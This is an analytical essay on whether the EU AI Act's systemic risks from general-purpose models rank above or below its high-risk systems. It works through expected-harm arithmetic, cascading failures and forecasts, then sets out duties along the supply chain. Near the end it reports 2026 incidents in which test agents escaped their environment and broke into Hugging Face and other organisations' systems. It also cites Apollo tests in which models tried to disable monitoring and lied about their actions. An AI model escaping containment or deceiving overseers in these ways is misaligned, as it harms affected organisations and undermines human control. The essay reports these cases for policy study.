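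Whoever does the calculation must also decide what event p refers to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm in one interaction with an AI system may be tiny while the chance of harm at some point in the year is large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a billion conversations a year and that each has one chance in 100 billion of giving decisive help to an attacker. The chance of at least one such conversation that year is about 1%. A provider could describe the same risk with either number, and the smaller one would make the model's risk seem negligible beside a hiring tool's. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". A fair comparison uses the same period for both products and counts all use of each in that period.

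### What expected harm leaves out

The formula R = p × s accounts for a model's reach but omits other features that make a risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues trace how the concept of systemic risk developed in finance. A widely cited definition by Kaufman and Scott contrasts the breakdown of a whole system with the failure of individual parts. It drew on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures spread through the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz placed more emphasis on how one event can set off a series of losses from one institution or market to the next.

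Disaster researchers use the term "systemic risk" more broadly. A publication of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, quoted in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, describes effects that cascade between sectors such as health, food and infrastructure as people, goods, money and information move among them. According to the publication, these effects could lead to the collapse of systems. Christakis and Karathanasis question whether the term suits powerful AI models at all, but their account of its ordinary meaning supports ranking systemic risk higher.

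Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and identified four features: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let harm spread unpredictably. The invented example above includes only scale. The other three features can make the harm from the model more severe than a count of its first victims would suggest.

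#### Cascades and shared models

A cascade can cause far more harm than the first failure alone. If attackers use a model to disable a power company, they may also stop the hospitals, water pumps and payment systems that depend on electricity. An estimate of s that covered only the power company's customers would be too low. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions an event that leads to a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community.

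Many products can also fail together because they share a model. Hacker and colleagues explain that if a leading language model is biased, the same bias can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Separate models can fail together too if their developers trained them on similar data.

This is one of the best-known arguments for "above", but it needs more than the fact that systems share a model. If the 5,000 systems in the example have independent faults, about 100 fail each year and harm about a million people. If all 5,000 run on one model and a single fault affects them all, most years pass without harm, but each year there is a 2% chance that 50 million people are harmed at once. The expected harm is a million people a year in both cases, so sharing a model makes the harm rarer and larger without changing the average.

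Ranking the shared failure as worse requires showing that harm is worse when it happens all at once, which is sometimes true. A job applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can apply to another employer, but an applicant whom every employer's software rejects for the same reason may find no work at all. Courts and regulators that can handle a million complaints a year may not be able to handle 50 million. In both cases the harm to each person rises with the number of other people affected, so h is no longer one unit. The German commission allowed for this by counting society's harm separately from the total.

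#### Irreversible and society-wide harm

Expected harm is an average over many years, which is a sensible guide when people can recover from one bad year before the next. It is a worse guide to irreversible harm. A bank can correct a credit score and compensate the customer, but nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen once they have spread, or restore a destroyed institution by paying damages.

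High-risk systems can also cause irreversible harm. Faulty diagnostic software may lead to a patient's death, and a faulty asylum tool may lead officials to send someone back to danger. These harms are permanent for the victims, but hospitals and asylum systems continue and can learn from the error. Irreversibility therefore supports ranking systemic risk higher only where society itself might not recover.

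Some effects on society have no individual victim whose losses can be counted. Uuk and colleagues describe political messages that might together change the result of an election without violating anyone's rights, and fake online content that reduces general trust without directly harming a particular person. In the formula s = n × h, the harm to each person, h, is close to zero, so the calculated total may be small even if the messages changed the election result. Regulators would have trouble detecting such effects with rules based on harm to the person affected by each decision.

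Uuk and colleagues also find that systemic risks usually build up gradually and rarely have a single source. This makes it harder to rank models by the harm they cause. If public trust declines over ten years because of many models, social media platforms and political campaigns, a regulator can't easily tell how much of the harm any one model caused.

### The risks in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a more concrete idea of the harms at issue. Experts wrote it to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act, and it appeared in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its Safety and Security chapter has providers always assess four risks:

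- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, such as a model helping someone make a weapon;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system;
- cyber offence, meaning the use of a model to attack computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how likely and severe each one is. Under the Code, a risk may be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities and reach, develops faster than people can respond, sets off further risks, or is hard to reverse. It may also be systemic if a few people could cause disproportionate harm. Those who rank systemic risk above high-risk systems give largely the same reasons.

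The list is still weak evidence for a ranking, because those negotiating the Code were not comparing its dangers with the uses in Annex III. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension among the negotiators over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to threats to fundamental rights, which might be more likely and affect many vulnerable people now. They compromised by putting the extreme dangers on the list of four and leaving providers to identify most threats to rights themselves.

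The Act's definition is also difficult to interpret. Systemic risk must be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of that word. A whole type of danger, such as cyberattacks, can hardly be specific to advanced models, because older models pose it too. They prefer a broad reading that covers any danger from the advanced models' capabilities, but they conclude that the Act and the official guidelines point to a narrower one. On that reading, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

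This affects the break-even calculation. If p₀ is the yearly probability of a biological attack with only older models available and p₁ is the probability once an advanced model is also available, the advanced model adds (p₁ − p₀) × s to the expected harm. Using p₁ alone would overstate the model's contribution by including attacks that would have happened anyway. In the invented example, an advanced model matches one high-risk system if it raises the yearly probability of harm to 10 million people by 0.002 percentage points. The same correction applies to high-risk systems. If a biased hiring tool replaces recruiters who were also biased, it adds only the difference between its discrimination and theirs. Comparing the total harm of a biological attack with all of a hiring tool's errors leaves out both corrections. Since both sides need the correction, it doesn't settle which risk ranks higher.

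### Whether harms to rights can be added

All these calculations assume that harms can be added together, which many lawyers doubt for fundamental rights. The European Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify AI's effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes set a price. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But it would be odd to infer that enough €400 breaches are worse than a wrongful imprisonment. Some legal scholars regard rights as moral boundaries that others may not cross, however large the sum of competing interests. On that view, a model that slightly harms 10 million people doesn't automatically rank above a police system that leads to a few false arrests.

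Gasiola and colleagues reply that judges can compare harms without pricing them. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks the two. Many such decisions could gradually produce a scale of severity, such as low, medium and high.

A scale of this kind supports only part of the case for ranking systemic risk above high-risk systems. Its levels are ordered but have no fixed distances between them, so we can't multiply them by the number of people affected or use them to calculate a break-even probability. If a model and a system threaten the same right to the same degree with similar probability, and the model threatens more people, the model is worse. But if the model threatens many people's privacy and the system threatens a few people's liberty, counting the people affected isn't enough, because we also have to judge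 how important privacy is relative to liberty.

### Discrimination in both categories

The two categories also share some harms. Recital 110 includes harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models, and discrimination is one of the 13 types of systemic risk that Uuk and colleagues found in the academic literature. Discrimination is also a main reason for regulating AI in hiring and credit through Annex III. If both categories include the same harm, the argument for ranking systemic risk higher can't be that its harms are of a worse kind.

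Supporters of ranking systemic risk higher can answer that the harm differs in scale. Hacker and colleagues consider discrimination systemic when it affects a substantial part of a protected group across the EU, and when disadvantages in work, housing and credit reinforce each other. One discriminatory output doesn't meet that standard. A model used in thousands of products might cause discrimination on that scale, which a single employer's hiring tool can't.

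The evidence that this danger is specific to the most advanced models is mixed. In some studies, larger models with suitable training showed less explicit bias, but in another, implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. That conclusion relies on reach as much as on capability, so it would also apply to an older model with enough users, even though the Act might not class that model as having systemic risk.

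The Code's signatories must always assess four risks, and discrimination is not one of them. The case for ranking systemic risk above high-risk systems is therefore strongest where the two categories overlap least, in dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, whose probability is also the hardest to estimate.

### Speculative estimates

A regulator can count the errors of hiring software, but the worst systemic harms may never have happened. Gasiola and colleagues explain that estimates of their probability then depend heavily on one's approach to statistics. Someone who estimates probability only from recorded frequency may assign zero to an event that has never occurred. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives, can assign a positive probability. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much with very rare events. In the invented example, a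 model with a 0.002% chance of causing the disaster each year has about a 0.2% chance of causing it within a century, so a hundred years without a disaster would be almost as likely if the danger were real as if it didn't exist.

Expert judgement can fill some of this gap if researchers ask experts how severe the risks are. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures from the literature. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks and discrimination. The experts considered many of the measures effective and technically feasible, and three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outside parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. But how well a risk can be mitigated doesn't determine how severe it is, so the survey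 doesn't show whether experts consider systemic risks more severe than the risks of hiring or medical software.

The academic literature is not much more help. Uuk and colleagues identified the 13 types of risk and 50 contributing sources from 86 documents, selected from an initial 1,781. They listed the types alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time, and they didn't judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Their search terms included "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", so the search would tend to find papers on the gravest scenarios. The review shows that researchers take a wide range of society-wide harms seriously enough to write about them, but not that these harms have a greater expected severity than those of Annex III.

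### Acting before the evidence is in

Someone who accepts that the estimates are speculative can still favor ranking systemic risk higher. The EU has long relied on the precautionary principle in environmental and health law, which permits protective measures while the science is uncertain. In AI regulation, the principle would let a regulator use the high end of a range of estimates instead of the middle. Suppose experts put the yearly probability that the model in the example harms 10 million people anywhere between 0.0001% and 1%. Its expected harm is then between 10 and 100,000 units, compared with 200 for the single high-risk system. A regulator who uses the high estimate would therefore rank the model far above the system, although the low estimate would put it below.

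Gasiola and colleagues take the drawbacks of precaution into account in their reading of the Act. In their view, regulators should weigh the expected harm against the benefits of a system's purpose, and the reduction in harm against the burden that rules place on companies and authorities. A high estimate of danger doesn't justify a rule that would barely reduce it. Precaution can also support ranking high-risk systems higher, since nobody knows all the long-term effects of letting software mark exams or assess asylum claims.

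The argument is stronger for models because a mistake about their risks may not be discovered until it has caused severe harm. If a hiring tool proves more discriminatory than its provider expected, an authority can find the pattern in the first few thousand decisions, order changes and compensate the applicants. But when a provider underestimates how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the first clear evidence may be an attack. Waiting for reliable figures would therefore do little harm in the case of the hiring tool but could do a great deal in the case of the model. This supports checking models earlier and more cautiously, even if their expected harm turns out to be no greater than that of high-risk systems.

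## Likelihood that depends on use: the case for placing systemic risk below

The case for ranking systemic risk below high risk rests on likelihood. A hiring tool starts sorting applicants as soon as an employer installs it, and its mistakes affect those applicants. A general-purpose model contributes to a disaster only if something else happens, such as an attacker getting past its safeguards and then carrying out an attack. A sequence of events is never more likely than its least likely step, so a harm that needs many steps may deserve less weight even if it would be severe.

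### The Grenoble argument in steps

*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* makes this argument in two short paragraphs. Its steps are:

1. The harm from a general-purpose model depends on how people later use it.
2. Nobody yet understands the capabilities of the most powerful models well, so their systemic risks are only potential.
3. The harms may never happen.
4. The duties that the Act places on providers may prevent them.
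5. A high-risk system already has a sensitive purpose.
6. Systemic risk is therefore less critical than high risk.

The first step is largely right. Carey explains that in finance a systemic failure starts inside the financial system, whereas many of the risks of general-purpose models come from their interaction with society. In the Act itself, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists conditions of misuse, access to tools and how a provider releases a model among the influences on systemic risk. These can differ between two copies of the same model, so the model alone doesn't determine how likely harm is.

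According to the same recital, systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle, including before anyone builds a product on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act's rules for models apply regardless of a model's eventual use. The legislators thus accepted that use affects the risk but didn't delay the duties until a model is used.

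### The evidence that systemic risk is uncertain

Christakis and Karathanasis write that the AI Act itself notes the "high complexity, multiple uncertainties, and major ambiguities" of systemic risks. Their footnote cites the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal. The passage reports Council conclusions of October 2020 about the opacity, complexity, bias and partial unpredictability of "certain AI systems". It doesn't mention systemic risk, which entered the Act's text three years later.

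According to the footnote, the passage predates general-purpose AI. The passage also undermines the contrast it is meant to support. The Council was worried about AI systems in general, and the Commission responded by proposing rules that were strictest, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. If complexity and unpredictability are reasons to rank a category lower, they apply to high-risk systems too.

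Carey offers better support, drawing four characteristics of systemic risk from the academic literature: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity, and ripple effects beyond the source of the risk. Complexity means that many interacting causes make the harm hard to identify and measure. Uncertainty means that scientists can't predict precisely when a harmful event will occur or what will follow, and ambiguity means that experts can read the same results differently. These three closely match the Grenoble description. But ripple effects are the main reason for ranking systemic risk higher, and a reader who takes the description from this literature has to accept them too.

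The second step relies on the Commission's statement that the capabilities of the largest models "are not yet well enough understood". The Commission wrote this in its December 2023 answers, which VLAIO reposted, to explain why models above the compute threshold should carry extra duties. It treated poor understanding as a reason for more caution. Christakis and Karathanasis report that reasoning accurately but then use the same poor understanding as a reason to rank systemic risk lower.

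### High-risk harm also depends on later events

A provider that sells exam-scoring software has already chosen a sensitive use, and students can't easily refuse to take part. No one has yet settled the uses of a general-purpose model in this way.

But a system's purpose does not cause harm by itself. Exam software harms a student only if a school uses it, the software gives a wrong score, and the teacher misses the mistake. Suppose a school is certain to use the software, the software has a 10% chance of making a serious error about a given student, and the teacher misses one in five such errors. The chance of harm to that student is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the chance that the school will ever use the software is only 50%, the chance of harm falls to 1%.

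The categories therefore differ in degree. Fewer steps usually remain between a high-risk system and harm, and the people who plan to use the system can examine those steps in advance. That is a good reason to think a typical high-risk system is more likely to harm someone than a model is in any single use. It doesn't follow that the system is more likely to cause harm than the model is across all its uses.

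### One likely use against many unlikely ones

Let u be the chance that a particular use occurs within a set period and h the chance that it causes harm if it does. The chance that this use occurs and causes harm is u × h, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − u × h. If the uses are independent of each other, the chance that none of them causes harm is the product of these terms. The chance of at least one harm is what remains:

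P = 1 − Π(1 − u × h)

The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all the uses together. In one invented example, a high-risk system has a single use, which is certain to occur and has a 2% chance of causing harm, so P = 1 − (1 − 1 × 0.02) = 2%. In a second invented example, a general-purpose model has 1,000 possible uses, each with a 10% chance of occurring and a 0.1% chance of causing harm if it does. Each use has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and causing harm, but P = 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%.

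| Possible uses of the model | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 202 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |

With these figures, the model is more likely than the system to cause harm once it has more than about 200 possible uses, even though each use is conditional and improbable. The conclusion that the model ranks lower therefore holds only below that number. Christakis and Karathanasis compare the system's one certain use with the model's uncertain uses but don't consider how many uses the model has.

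Under the same formula, they could be right if a developer released a model to only a few customers, or if most of its uses were as harmless as writing poems, with h close to zero. Mondaq describes a restricted release in 2026, when Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to its Claude Mythos model because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Mondaq expects other providers to do the same. A provider can lower u in this way before it knows much about h.

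A high-risk system can also have many chances to cause harm, because it usually makes the same kind of decision about many people. VLAIO gives the Commission's example of facial recognition, where even a 0.1% error rate is a lot if the system checks tens of thousands of people. At that rate, a system that checks 30,000 people makes about 30 errors. A busy high-risk system is therefore almost certain to cause harm every year if one false match counts as harm, but harm is unlikely in both categories if only a disaster counts.

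The formula measures only likelihood, so it gives every harm the same weight, whether it is a wrong exam mark or an attack on a hospital. A full ranking also needs the severity of each harm.

### When the uses share one model

The 9.5% depends on the assumption that the uses fail independently, which products built on one model often won't do.

Now suppose the 0.1% is the chance that the model has a serious defect that causes harm in every use that occurs. About 100 of the 1,000 possible uses occur, and at least one almost certainly does, so the chance of at least one harm is about 0.1%. If the defect exists, it causes harm in about 100 uses. The expected number of harmful uses is 0.1 in both versions of the example. If half the danger comes from a shared defect and half from faults in the separate products, the chance of at least one harm is about 4.9%.

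Sharing a model supports ranking systemic risk below high-risk systems if the measure is how often something goes wrong. But ranking by frequency alone would put almost any systemic risk near the bottom, because shared failures are rarer than independent ones.

Misuse can also become more likely everywhere at once if someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards. And the 0.1% chance of a serious defect applies to only one version of a model, which providers regularly replace. A provider that releases a new version every month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious defect, has about a 1.2% chance of releasing at least one defective version in a year.

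### Whether the duties on providers lower the rank

Christakis and Karathanasis hope that providers could manage systemic risks effectively through risk assessment and governance. If so, the remaining risk may be small.

As Gasiola and colleagues explain, providers of high-risk systems also have a preventive duty to reduce risk until what remains is acceptable. A fair comparison therefore takes both categories before their duties apply, or both afterwards. Suppose a model has a 4% yearly chance of causing serious harm, which its provider's precautions cut to 1%, while precautions cut a high-risk system's chance from 2% to 1%. The model is more dangerous before precautions and equally dangerous after them. It looks safer only if we compare its risk after precautions with the system's risk before them.

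Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as starting from the risk that a system would pose without regulation, which favours comparing risks before taking the duties into account. The same logic applies to models. If a legislator ranked models low because the duties worked, and then relaxed the duties because models ranked low, the legislator would remove the reason for the low rank.

### Low probability and unknown probability

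The third step, that systemic harms may never happen, can mean that they are unlikely or that nobody knows how likely they are. Statisticians call chance variation in a well-understood process, such as a casino game, aleatoric uncertainty, and a lack of knowledge about the process epistemic uncertainty. Gasiola and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to include epistemic uncertainty in a probability. Carey introduces this kind of uncertainty with a remark by Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied nuclear accidents, that nuclear plants had not yet run long enough for their dangers to become clear. Carey thinks the same may be true of AI.

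In an invented example, long experience shows that a high-risk system has a 2% chance of causing serious harm each year. Experts know much less about a new model. They think there is a 90% chance that it is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 20% chance of causing serious harm each year. Its average risk is therefore 0.1 × 20% = 2%, the same as the system's.

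New evidence changes the two estimates by different amounts. After five years without harm, the estimate for the system is still about 2%, because five more years add little to a long record. For the model, the same five years lower the probability that it is the dangerous kind from 10% to about 3.5%, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.7%. But if the model causes serious harm even once, the experts know that it is the dangerous kind, and their estimate rises to 20%.

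An estimate of an unknown probability can therefore equal a known probability today and be far above or below it next year. This gives a regulator a reason to pay for testing, because the results could change the ranking. Legislators expected this kind of learning when they wrote the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* says people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it goes on the market. Learning after release is reassuring only if the first harm is small enough to recover from.

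Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider who estimates risk only from recorded harms has an incentive to collect little data. This incentive applies to a hiring tool as much as to a general-purpose model. They recommend making several estimates, each using a different interpretation of probability, which would at least show when a low figure depends on one favourable assumption.

### Recorded harms from high-risk uses

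Supporters of ranking high-risk systems higher can point to harms that have already happened. Each case needs checking to see whether the AI system involved fits the Act's definition of high-risk, which will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The Council of the EU explained in 2025, when the postponement of the high-risk rules was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies.

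The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the clearest case. The tax authority used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that year that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. Officials had demanded large sums back over small mistakes, and families fell deep into debt. Annex III covers access to essential public benefits, and the model profiled people, so a similar system would very probably be high-risk.

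The harm still depended on what happened after the model scored a case. The model flagged cases for review, but officials decided to reclaim the money, and the inquiry also blamed a harsh law and the ministers and judges who applied it. In the formula, the use was certain and h was high because the institutions around the model were failing.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did more damage but is weaker evidence about AI. The government spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned too much while on welfare. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal. Its purpose would match Annex III, but the AI Act's definition of an AI system leaves out software that only carries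 out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic of this kind, so the scheme probably wouldn't qualify.

In the third case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board named the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road. In the EU, such software could be high-risk as a safety component of a car, although the Act leaves most car rules to other laws. The death also happened during testing, before Uber had a finished product to sell.

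These cases establish that AI causes serious harm when used for the kinds of sensitive purpose that the high-risk category covers. They don't show how likely that harm is, because inquiries investigate systems that went wrong. To estimate h, a regulator would also need to know how many similar systems ran without causing harm, and for how long.

### Recorded harms from capable models

In 2024, the Grenoble article could reasonably describe the harms of advanced models as hypothetical. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model can be dangerous because of its capabilities, whatever use its provider intends. Its examples include a thief who steals a model to speed up weapons development and a developer that uses its own model internally, out of sight of regulators. It argues that the model underneath a hiring system might pose a systemic risk while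 still in training. Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a jet engine that could go into many different machines.

AI models can also cause harm while they are being tested, as happened in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems after a configuration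 error left the test environment connected to the internet.

No downstream product was involved in these incidents, so they contradict the idea that a model can cause harm only after someone builds something on it. Testing is itself a use, and every serious developer is certain to test its models, so u is 1 for testing. The Act also requires providers to test systemic-risk models, which makes it harder to rely on providers' duties to prevent the harm. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that both companies had signed the Code of Practice. The incidents don't prove that the duties fail, since nobody knows how many others they prevented.

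The damage was limited. According to Hardwareluxx, the attack on Hugging Face left the platform's other public models and datasets untouched. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that agents had entered other companies' services and caused damage. But she didn't describe disruption across a sector or to the general public. The incidents show that h is above zero for unauthorised access to particular organisations. They are much weaker evidence about society-wide damage, which would need further failures after the first break-in.

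Regulators also don't know how often such incidents happen, so for now any count is a minimum. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which models had caused them.

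The law may keep the number of reported incidents low. The Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that it does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If providers can lawfully leave some failures unreported, a short official list will be weak evidence that their models are safe.

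Independent evaluations, such as the Apollo Research tests that Kierans and colleagues cite, provide another kind of evidence. In December 2024 Apollo, which tests models for deception, reported on artificial scenarios in which misleading the people in charge would help a model reach a goal that the testers had given it. Five leading models of the time were deceptive in at least one scenario, for instance by trying to switch off monitoring or by lying about what they had done. Tests like these show that a model can act harmfully under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions will occur outside the laboratory, so they provide some evidence about h and very little about u.

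### Forecasts

The best available figures for harms that have never happened come from people who forecast under published rules. In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models came to match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems.

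If such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to roughly 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide, and more if it would kill more people. The experts also thought that safeguards on models, together with stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the probability back to about 0.4%, which would cut the increase to 100 expected deaths a year. This is the best support for the fourth step of the Grenoble argument, but someone has to put the safeguards in place, and the AI Act doesn't make the DNA checks a duty of model providers.

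The survey also shows how quickly an unlikely condition can be met. Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until at least 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the test, they found that a model OpenAI had released in April 2025 may already have matched them. The experts' estimate of when models would gain the capability was wrong by years, so their estimate of what would follow also deserves caution.

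Forecasts of larger catastrophes vary more. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was about 12% among AI specialists and 2% among forecasters with strong records on other subjects. Months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, did little to narrow the gap. Both groups thought the catastrophe would probably never happen, as Christakis and Karathanasis say of systemic risks. But in a world of 8 billion people, even a 2% chance means an expected 16 million deaths.

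## When one product falls into both categories

One product can fall into both categories because the Act attaches systemic risk to the model and high risk to the system around it. For example, a company may sell a tool for ranking job applicants that runs on one of the world's most capable models. The tool is then a high-risk system with a systemic-risk model inside it. The arguments for "above" and "below" are framed as if a product had to belong to one category or the other.

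The line between model and system is not obvious. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms in academic papers and in policy and standards documents, but only 43 of AI models. Carey points out that the Act defines general-purpose AI models but does not define "AI model". Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists only of its trained parameters and architecture. On that definition, a firm changes the model if it retrains the parameters, but only the system if it filters the model's answers.

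The line between a model and the app built on it can decide who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

### Four products

Four products illustrate the possible combinations:

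| Product | Model | System | Who carries the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool on a leading general-purpose model | Systemic risk | High-risk | The model's provider, the tool's provider and the employer |
| Hiring tool on a small specialised model | Not general-purpose | High-risk | The tool's provider and the employer |
| General chatbot on a leading model, with no listed use | Systemic risk | Transparency duties only | The model's provider, and the chatbot's provider for transparency |
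| Spam filter on a small specialised model | Not general-purpose | Minimal risk | Nobody, under these rules |

Both hiring tools are high-risk, whatever the size of their models, because Annex III lists recruitment, and neither can use the exemption if it profiles applicants. As a rough test, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A small model that only scores how well a CV matches a job description fails that test, so the firm has no duties for the model. It still has the same duties for the tool as a competitor that builds on a leading model.

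If another company developed the chatbot's model, that company has to address the systemic risk. The spam filter's maker has no duties, and would still have none if it replaced its small model with a leading one. The leading model's provider would have the same duties as before, because a model stays in the systemic-risk category even when it is used in a harmless product.

The two labels can affect each other indirectly. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that models should estimate how confident they are in each answer, which would help high-risk systems meet the requirements on accuracy and human oversight. A popular method is to train several copies of a model, typically five, and compare their answers. If one copy takes 3 × 10^24 operations to train, five take 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the compute threshold. A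 provider that used this method to make its model more suitable for hiring could bring it into the systemic-risk category, at least if the Commission counted the copies as one model.

### The hiring tool along the supply chain

Suppose one company developed a leading model, another built the hiring tool that runs on it, and a third uses the tool to recruit staff.

The model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The European Commission says developers of free and open-source models may be exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A hiring firm may therefore be entitled to more documentation about a leading model than about a modest open-source one.

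For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the hiring firm and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that these rules cover suppliers of inputs as well as companies with a formal role in the high-risk system. It also warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. A hiring product might take its model from one company, its database of job skills from another and its video-interview software from a third.

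The developer's documents don't make the tool lawful. The developer can describe how it trained and tested the model in general, but it probably doesn't know how the model ranks applicants for a nursing job in Lyon. The hiring firm, as the provider of the high-risk system, has to find that out, carry out the conformity assessment, register the tool and write instructions for employers. The employer, as a deployer, has to arrange human oversight. The Commission says that an employer that merely buys licences for a model already on the market needn't verify that the model complies with the Act.

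#### When someone else becomes the provider

These roles can change after the tool goes on sale. The European Commission lists three situations in which Article 25(1) may give a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
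- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells the hiring tool under its own brand becomes a provider in the first way, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. An employer that sets up a meeting assistant to score job interviews becomes one in the third way. The hiring firm is a provider even without Article 25, because it built a new system on the model.

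Under Article 25(2), the original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still supply information and reasonable technical help. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

The hiring firm is the provider of the tool, but the developer remains the provider of the model. The European Commission considers a company that modifies a general-purpose model to be its new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations and the firm uses 10^21 to adapt the model to CVs. The threshold would be 10^25 operations, 10,000 times what the firm used.

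It is not always clear who holds which role. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions wrote to the Commission in July 2026 to warn that its draft guidelines could put duties on the wrong actors. When a tribunal uses AI in a case, the regulated party might be the tribunal, the institution administering it, or both. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

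### One company with both roles

Several developers of leading models also sell products that run on them. According to Recital 97, a company that sells a system built on its own general-purpose model must meet the obligations for both models and systems. If such a company sold a hiring tool, it would have to assess the model's systemic risks and put the tool through a conformity assessment. It could reuse some test results, but a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks may still rank women below equally qualified men.

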